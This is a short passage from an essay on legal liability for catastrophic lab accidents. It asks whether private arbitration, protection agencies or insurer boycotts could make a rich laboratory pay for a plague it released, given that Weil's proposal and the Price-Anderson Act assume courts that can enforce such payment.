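Weil's proposal and the Price-Anderson Act both need courts that can make a rich company pay. Private arbitrators can settle a dispute between parties who have agreed to accept their decision, but a plague kills people who never signed a contract with the laboratory that released it. The victims' protection agencies would have to seize the laboratory's assets by force, and the laboratory's own agency might defend them. Insurers could agree not to cover anyone who dealt with an uninsured laboratory, which would put pressure on it without violence. But this would work only while nearly all insurers kept to the agreement, and one that broke it could charge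 such laboratories a very high price.
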